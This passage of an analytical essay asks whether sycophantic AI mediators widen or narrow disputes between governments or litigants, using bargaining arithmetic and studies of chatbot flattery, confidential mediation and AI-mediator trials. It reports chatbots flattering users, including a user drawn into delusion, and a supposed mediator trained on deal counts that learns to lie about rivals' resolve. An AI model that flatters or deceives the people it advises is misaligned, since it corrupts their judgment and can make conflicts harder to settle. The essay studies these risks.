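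Suppose instead that each government initially gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, so D is 0.30. Each gives the mediator's figure as much weight as its own (w = 0.5) and expects no flattery (b' = 0). War would cost them 0.20 in total, so a deal is possible only if the gap is at most 0.20.

| Advice | Tilt on each side | Gap afterwards | Is a deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 0.30 | no |
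| honest | 0 | 0.15 | yes |
| slightly flattering | 0.04 | 0.19 | yes, barely |
| moderately flattering | 0.10 | 0.25 | no |
| very flattering | 0.20 | 0.35 | no |

Without a mediator, no deal is possible. The slightly flattering mediator creates a bargaining range of 0.01, while an honest one would create a range of 0.05, so flattering advice can be better than no advice and still be worse than honest advice. The moderately flattering mediator brings the governments closer together, but not close enough for a deal, and the very flattering one leaves them further apart than they were.

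In this formula, advice widens the gap when the unexpected part of the tilt is more than half of the original gap, whatever weight the governments give to the advice. That limit is 0.15 in the example. In the motorcycle case, players who hadn't listed their weaknesses disagreed by about 22 percent of the stake, which would put the limit at 11 percentage points. Even a mediator that flatters rivals considerably can therefore reduce a large disagreement. But rivals who agreed about the odds beforehand have nothing to gain from its advice, and any flattery they don't expect makes them disagree.

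If the governments expect exactly the tilt they get, even the very flattering mediator leaves a gap of only 0.15, the same as an honest one. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users know only the average tilt and how much it varies. The less predictable the tilt, the less weight a rational user gives to the advice, including the honest part of it. If a government is as uncertain about the tilt as it is about the war, and the mediator's own margin of error is equally large, the weight falls from a half to a third. Even if the tilt then turns out exactly as expected, the gap narrows only to 0.20, which uses up the whole bargaining range.

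### What the mediator has to know

The gap closes in the formula because the mediator has information of its own and gives both governments the same underlying estimate, despite flattering each of them. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks was in this position, with information about how tax brackets work and how markets have behaved in the past. People with opposite leanings converged more when it mentioned more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it gave a number close to that answer. They didn't converge more in longer conversations, so extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the result. There was also no sign that supporting arguments made the opposing ones easier to accept.

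In the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the chatbot had only one person's account, so it had little information that could have corrected it. This and the lack of a group that received no advice probably explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

Suppose the mediator in the valley has no information of its own and repeats each government's estimate back to it with a tilt. Nothing then pulls the estimates together, and the new gap is D + 2w(b − b'). With the numbers from the table, a tilt of 0.04 widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the gap narrowed to 0.19 when the mediator had its own information. The chatbot that Batista and Griffiths describe is close to this case, because its examples depend on the user's hunch.

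A real mediator can tell both governments something they don't know if it has studied satellite images and the history of similar wars, but not if it relies on each government's own briefing. Private sessions make that reliance more likely. Each government reveals different things in confidence, so the mediator may end up using different information with each one.

### Do people really subtract the tilt?

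In the table, the slightly flattering mediator narrows the gap even though neither government suspects it of flattery. An ordinary chatbot might likewise bring people's views closer together simply because its information outweighs its modest flattery, so Conlon and Schwardmann's main result doesn't show that people discount flattery.

The study's best evidence that people discount flattery is that those who used AI tools at least once a week converged more than those who used them less. Frequent users may have learned how much a chatbot flatters. But they also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may just have given the advice more weight, which would also narrow the gap.

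Other findings suggest that many people don't correct for flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that participants thought flattering chatbots were unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected participants no less when they trusted the source less. Suspecting flattery may not protect people either. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during long conversations with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral into delusion. Research they cite found that some people become sceptical when they notice flattery, while others accept or even welcome it.

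On this evidence, it seems more likely that the ordinary chatbot's flattering bias was small compared with the information it provided than that most people corrected for it accurately. If people do correct well for flattery, even a heavily flattering mediator is harmless once they are used to it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how large the bias is and how much the mediator knows.

Governments might also react differently from people deciding how much to pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may have more effect on questions tied to people's identity, such as politics and conflicts between groups. They note that in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard models did not affect attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did. A border dispute is tied to identity, but a government with firm views may also pay little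 attention to the mediator, which limits both the harm and the benefit. If the weight on the advice is only 0.1, the very flattering mediator in the table widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.31, while an honest one narrows it to 0.27.

Peace talks also last longer than Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which participants completed all ten tasks in about an hour. They found no clear change in the effect between a participant's first five tasks and the last five. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a three-week study among their five experiments and found that flattering AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. That is a reason to worry about long exposure, but it doesn't show whether ministers who consulted a flattering mediator for months would learn to discount its forecasts or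 come to depend on them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave flattering AI advice to both sides of a live negotiation and measured whether they reached a deal. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions but never bargained with each other. The roommates in Bergen and Kraus's study prepared for a negotiation that didn't take place. The case against a flattering mediator therefore combines two separate findings: that flattery can change what people believe, and that inflated beliefs can prevent a settlement.

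The motorcycle case would be a good way to test them together. Both players would read the file and guess the judge's award. Each would then talk privately with an honest adviser, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot told to flatter, while some pairs would get no adviser. Everyone would guess again before negotiating. The group without an adviser is essential because flattering advice might be better than no advice but worse than honest advice. Warning half of the flattered pairs about the bias would show whether people can correct for it.

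Such an experiment might have to be large. About 40 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop in the settlement rate from 94 to 72 percent, like the one in the experiment on the timing of roles. If flattery lowered the rate only from 72 to 62 percent, researchers would need about 340 pairs in each group.

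## How would a mediator that narrows the gap behave differently?

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to warn Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, that the British would fight if there was no settlement and that the United States would support them. By Haig's account, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The British did fight. Haig's warning was accurate and unflattering, but it achieved nothing because Galtieri didn't believe it.

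In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) explains the difference by what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he had a reason to say that the British would fight whether or not he believed it. Russia was close to Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate the danger from NATO.

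The two cases differ in other ways. NATO had already been bombing Serbia for months, while Galtieri had not yet seen the British fight. Kydd also cites Andrew Stigler's counterargument that Russia's interests had diverged from Milosevic's by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Kydd also claims, more surprisingly, that a neutral mediator has the same problem as Haig. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war wants each government to make concessions, and a government concedes more if it thinks its rival will fight. The mediator would therefore tell each government that its rival will fight, whether or not the mediator believed it, so neither government would learn anything from the message. Economists call such messages cheap talk. They are as easy to send when false as when true, so people believe them only if the sender has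 a reason to be truthful.

In Slantchev and Tarar's example, a satisfied state S can offer its rival D 0.6 of the prize, which D accepts whether it is strong or weak, or 0.3, which only a weak D accepts. Suppose D is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without advice, S makes the low offer, and war follows half the time.

Suppose a mediator has intelligence that D is weak, from a source that is right 80 percent of the time. If the mediator tells S this and S believes it, S makes the low offer, with a 20 percent risk of war. If the mediator says that D is strong and S believes it, S makes the generous offer and there is no war. A mediator that cares only about peace would always say "strong", so S, knowing this, ignores the mediator and the risk of war stays at 50 percent.

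A mediator that also wants S to keep more of the prize has a reason to tell S when its intelligence indicates a weak D, because the low offer then gives S 0.60 on average, compared with 0.40 from the generous one. S can therefore believe this mediator when it says that D is strong. The risk of war falls to 10 percent, because war happens only when the mediator mistakes a strong D for a weak one.

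The mediator doesn't have to be very partial. If a war would hurt the mediator as much as it would hurt S, the mediator only has to care about S's share about a tenth as much as S does. A mediator can also be too partial. Kydd describes one "more royalist than the king", who would discourage concessions that S would want to make if it knew the truth.

Kydd cites some evidence that fits this account. In Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. However, many of these mediators were great powers, which could also use rewards and threats to make an ally concede.

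When two governments want the same land, one mediator can't favour both. A flattering AI mediator may still seem to each government to be on its side, and each may trust it as it would an ally. But Kydd's partisan mediator wants its side to do well, which gives it a reason to deliver unwelcome news. An AI trained on human approval has learned to produce answers that people like, which is different from wanting them to do well.

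Developers could also recreate the peacemaker's problem by mistake. If they rewarded an AI mediator only for the number of deals it reached, it could learn to tell every government that its rival was ready to fight. Governments that knew about this training would have good reason to ignore its warnings.

### The peacemaker's lie and the flatterer's lie

The peacemaker's lie makes both sides more cautious, the opposite of the flatterer's effect. In the river valley, suppose the two armies are evenly matched and war would cost each government 0.1. If a flatterer raises each side's estimate of its own chances by 0.12, no deal is possible. If a peacemaker lowers each estimate by 0.12, A will accept as little as 0.28 of the valley and B will concede up to 0.72, so the bargaining range grows to 0.44, from 0.20 under accurate estimates.

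If a mediator lies to make peace, a government that believes the lie may settle for 28 percent of the valley when it could have insisted on 40. It may also want to reopen the deal if it discovers the truth.

People also seem less likely to suspect a flatterer of bias, as Rathje and colleagues found with chatbots. A government has more reason to question a mediator's motives when it hears that it should give up land than when it hears that it can keep it.

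### When a flatterer brings bad news

A flattering adviser's warning that the enemy is strong should be especially convincing, provided the listener knows about the adviser's bias and the adviser does sometimes give bad news. Kydd mentions a model by Randall Calvert in which advice that goes against an adviser's known bias is highly informative.

Even then, a mediator that tells the truth more often can cause more wars. Suppose D is strong in 70 cases out of 100, often enough that S makes the generous offer. If the mediator always says "weak" and S knows this, S ignores it and there is no war. If the mediator instead tells the truth in half of the cases where D is strong, S believes "weak" enough to gamble on the low offer, as in the earlier example of a mediator that might be honest or a flatterer. War then follows in the other half of those cases, or 35 out of 100 overall.

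The mediator's occasional candour makes S believe its bad news, but also trust its good news more. That candour does more harm than good if S would otherwise have been careful. But if D is strong in only 50 cases out of 100, S would have made the low offer without any advice, and there would have been 50 wars. The same half-candid mediator reduces that to 25. A mediator that never gives bad news prevents none of the 50, while an honest one that always recognised a strong D could prevent them all.

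These calculations assume that S knows its mediator is a flatterer. A government that thinks its mediator is objective won't give the mediator's bad news extra weight, and will take the good news at face value.

### Why a mediator shouldn't always tell everything

A mediator can avoid flattery without telling both sides everything. The economist Roger Myerson showed that a mediator with no money, power or information of its own can make peace more likely by keeping what each side tells it confidential. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani developed this idea into a model of international disputes in *Mediation and Peace* (2015), and Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested it in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020).

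In the test, two players have to divide 100 points. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Fighting destroys 30 points. A strong player takes the remaining 70 from a weak one, while players of equal strength get 35 each. A strong player who knows nothing about the opponent expects 52.5 points from a fight, halfway between 70 and 35, so it refuses an even split.

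The mediator asks each player in confidence whether it is strong or weak. It then follows a rule that both players know:

- If both say they are weak, it recommends an even split.
- If one says strong and the other weak, it recommends 70 points for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times out of eight, and an even split the other three times.
- If both say they are strong, it recommends an even split half of the time. Otherwise it walks away, and they fight.

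If everyone is honest and the mediator recommends an even split, a strong player can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The opponent has a 57 percent chance of being strong too, which makes a fight worth exactly 50 points on average, so the player has no reason to refuse the split. If the mediator had revealed that the opponent was weak, the strong player would have fought for the 70 points.

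The mediator's threat to walk away discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. Under this rule, one dispute in eight ends in a fight. If the recommendations always revealed the opponent's strength, the mediator would have to walk away more often to keep weak players honest, and by the same calculation at least one dispute in five would end in a fight.

Casella and colleagues had 72 people, mostly students, play this version of the game with a computer as the mediator. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they messaged their opponents directly. But peace was no more frequent. Strong players who had answered honestly rejected more than a third of the even splits the computer recommended.

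Part of the problem is that the rule has no margin for error. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, a strong player offered an even split is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and does better by fighting. Casella and colleagues also let participants act as mediators, both in this version and in one with fewer strong players. Across the two versions, peace was about eight percentage points less frequent with these mediators than when players communicated directly. Confidentiality may therefore make players more candid without producing more deals.

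Casella and colleagues cite a result by Fey and Ramsay that such a mediator can't do better than direct talks if the two sides are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting.

Confidentiality might still help before a dispute begins. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) models countries that secretly decide whether to arm. Direct peace talks help strong countries avoid war, which makes arming less risky. More countries may then arm, and the overall risk of war can rise. In the model, a mediator can broker peace without encouraging countries to arm. Casella and colleagues urge caution about this result too, because it depends on the kind of withholding that worked poorly in their experiment.

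Kydd objects that Myerson's mediator is an automaton. A human mediator who wanted peace would find it hard to walk away after learning enough to prevent a fight. An AI mediator might do better, since its developers could publish the rule in advance and make the system follow it. The two governments would still need a way to check that the system followed the rule, and a language model may follow instructions less reliably than the short program in the experiment.

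Withholding information in this way is different from inflating someone's chances. When everyone is honest, a strong player who sees an even split correctly concludes that there is a 57 percent chance the opponent is strong too. A flatterer would tell that player the opponent was weak, and would be wrong 57 percent of the time. But a mediator can also flatter by leaving things out, for example by telling each government only the facts in its favour. Withholding information is not flattery as long as a listener who takes the mediator's messages at face value ends up with beliefs that are right on average.

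### Asking each side about its weaknesses

Human mediators often ask questions that make people's expectations more realistic. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen described meeting each side separately, which lets them ask things that are hard to raise in front of the other party. One gave the example "Could you actually pay this?" Another explained that in private, people don't have to save face or make an admission in front of someone they don't trust. Private meetings therefore make it easier to test whether people's expectations are realistic, although they would also hide a mediator's flattery.

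Questions may also get around Galtieri's objection, because someone who finds a weakness in their own case doesn't have to take the mediator's word for it.

Babcock and colleagues tested a version of this without a mediator, using the motorcycle case. After reading the file, half the pairs learned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected. Each of these players then had to write down the weaknesses of their own case.

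Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle (4 percent), compared with nine of the other 26 (35 percent). Their plaintiffs' predictions of the award exceeded their defendants' by an average of $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other 26. The pairs who had listed weaknesses also settled sooner, and their average legal costs were about half as high ($13,478 against $27,308). If the same exercise reduced the optimism gap over the river valley from 0.22 to 0.05, two governments with no possible deal would gain a bargaining range of 0.15.

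This is the most encouraging result for anyone designing a mediator, because the exercise takes so little effort. But it comes from a single experiment with business students, who may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The instructions combined a warning with the list, so the list may not account for the whole effect, although a warning alone had made no difference in the researchers' earlier work.

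Professionals may be harder to help. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, reports a researcher's conclusion that lawyers favour their own side's case and that this bias is hard to correct.

An AI mediator could easily ask officials to list their weaknesses, but a flattering one might respond by explaining why none of them is serious. Bergen and Kraus made their system less affirming by giving it new instructions that included reality testing. Users can also ask for criticism themselves. *Resisting Sycophancy*, a post on a dispute-resolution blog, recommends starting a chat by asking the AI to challenge assumptions and avoid automatic praise, but it warns that AI tools don't always follow such instructions, especially in long or emotional conversations.

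### Giving both sides the same forecast

A mediator that has to give both governments the same forecast can't tell each one that it will probably win. If the forecast gives A a 60 percent chance, both governments can see that B has a 40 percent chance. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, note that litigants who agree on the odds would both be better off settling. This holds even if the forecast is wrong, though a wrong forecast may shift the terms in one side's favour.

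The forecast only works if both sides take it seriously. Suppose A gives itself a 65 percent chance of winning, B puts A's chance at 35 percent, and war would cost the two sides a combined 0.20. The mediator tells both that A's chance is 60 percent. If each moves halfway towards that figure, A's estimate becomes 62.5 percent and B's becomes 47.5 percent. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, which is less than the cost of war, so a deal is possible. But the forecast is worse news for B than for A, and B may suspect the mediator of favouring A. If B ignores the forecast and A still moves halfway, the gap is 0.275 and there is no deal.

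A joint forecast could also reveal secrets. If the mediator bases it on what each government disclosed in private, a strong government might learn from it that its rival is weak, which is what Myerson's mediator avoids. A safer forecast would use only information that both sides already have, like the shared file in the motorcycle case. The mediator could still use private sessions to question each government about its plans.

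Nobody appears to have tested a joint AI forecast in a live negotiation. The closest evidence is the motorcycle case experiment, in which 94 percent of the pairs who formed a view of the case before learning their roles reached a settlement. But those players reached their own conclusions, which may be easier to accept than a machine's.

### Letting the parties bet on their disagreement

Some parties will stay optimistic whatever the mediator does, but they can still limit the damage. In 2004, a truck driver looking for his dropped phone crashed into a pickup truck and injured its driver, Delbert Sanders. The defendants admitted liability but disputed how serious Sanders's back injury was. They offered $500,000 and he wanted $1.3 million, so the case went to trial, and the jury awarded him $5.25 million.

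The defendants paid only $1.5 million. Before the verdict, the two sides had signed a high-low agreement that guaranteed Sanders at least $300,000 and capped the payment at $1.5 million. The case shows how such a contract protects people whose forecasts are wrong, though it isn't an example of mutual optimism, because both sides had badly underestimated the jury.

Prescott and colleagues model a trial that can end in either a high or a low award. If both sides dislike risk and nothing else limits the contract, the best difference between the high and low payments is

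ln(oP / oD) / (aP + aD)

Here oP and oD are the odds that the plaintiff and the defendant give to a high award, and aP and aD measure how much each dislikes risk. If the two sides agree on the odds, the logarithm is zero and both payments are the same, as in an ordinary settlement. If the plaintiff puts the chance of a high award at 60 percent and the defendant at 40 percent, oP is 2.25 times oD. At 70 and 30 percent, the ratio is 5.4 and the difference between the payments roughly doubles. Parties who dislike risk more make a smaller bet.

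Almost 4 percent of litigated claims in data from a large American insurer had a high-low agreement in place when a trial or arbitration resolved them. Prescott and colleagues found that the claims with these agreements fitted their model, but they don't claim to know the parties' motives.

Governments can't easily copy this for a war, because no court would make the victor respect the lower limit. They would also still pay for the war. But two governments could send the dispute over the valley to a tribunal and agree beforehand that each will keep at least 30 percent. Each could still expect to win most of the rest. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, argue more generally that parties can settle some parts of a dispute and leave others to a court. A mediator that can't change either side's forecast could look for a partial deal like this.

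### Warmth without false hope

A mediator can do all of this warmly. People may refuse to compromise because giving way would threaten their sense of who they are, and affirming their worth might make compromise easier. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen and his colleagues had some people affirm their personal integrity, for example by thinking about a value that mattered to them, before negotiating over abortion policy. Those people made more concessions, but only when the situation drew attention to their convictions on the issue. When the researchers emphasised the goal of compromise instead, affirmation made people less open to it.

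So affirmation can help, but it doesn't reliably produce concessions. These experiments didn't involve AI, and praise from a chatbot may not have the same effect as reflecting on one's own values.

The distinction between a person and their position is still useful. A mediator can tell a minister that she has served her country well and that her anger about the border is understandable, then ask what would happen if the first attack failed. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people's views changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, so a mediator could probably keep much of its warmth if it was strict about the facts. It may need that warmth, because when Bergen and Kraus made their system less affirming, it no longer clearly increased students' trust in the mediator.

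### What trials of AI mediators have found

Recent trials suggest AI mediators are good at calming people down and proposing compromises. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, over a basketball jersey, a refund and some angry reviews. Some sellers had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator and some had no mediator.

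After the AI mediator stepped in, the average negative-emotion score of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators had no clear effect. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the humans. It also seemed to help the parties find more valuable deals when their priorities differed, though the effect on their combined score fell just short of statistical significance.

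Another language model, GPT-4.1, produced the emotion scores. Its ratings agreed moderately well with people's ratings on anger but hardly at all on fear and sadness, which the negative score also includes.

The evidence on agreement is weaker. Disputes ended without agreement 47 percent of the time with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 800 disputes per group to reliably detect a real difference of 7 percentage points, the gap between the AI mediator and no mediator.

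In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had 106 people compare unlabelled AI and human interventions in earlier disputes over the same jersey. Seventy-one preferred the AI's and 35 the human's. In a second study, 98 pairs of people argued while an untrained person mediated. Outcomes tended to be better when the mediator acted more like a language model would have. This correlation may not be causal, since some disputes may have been easier both to settle and to mediate in the way the model would have.

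Observers' preferences are also a poor test for flattery, because people often like a flattering message. In both experiments with live mediators, the mediator wrote in a chat that both parties could read, so it couldn't tell the buyer and seller different things.
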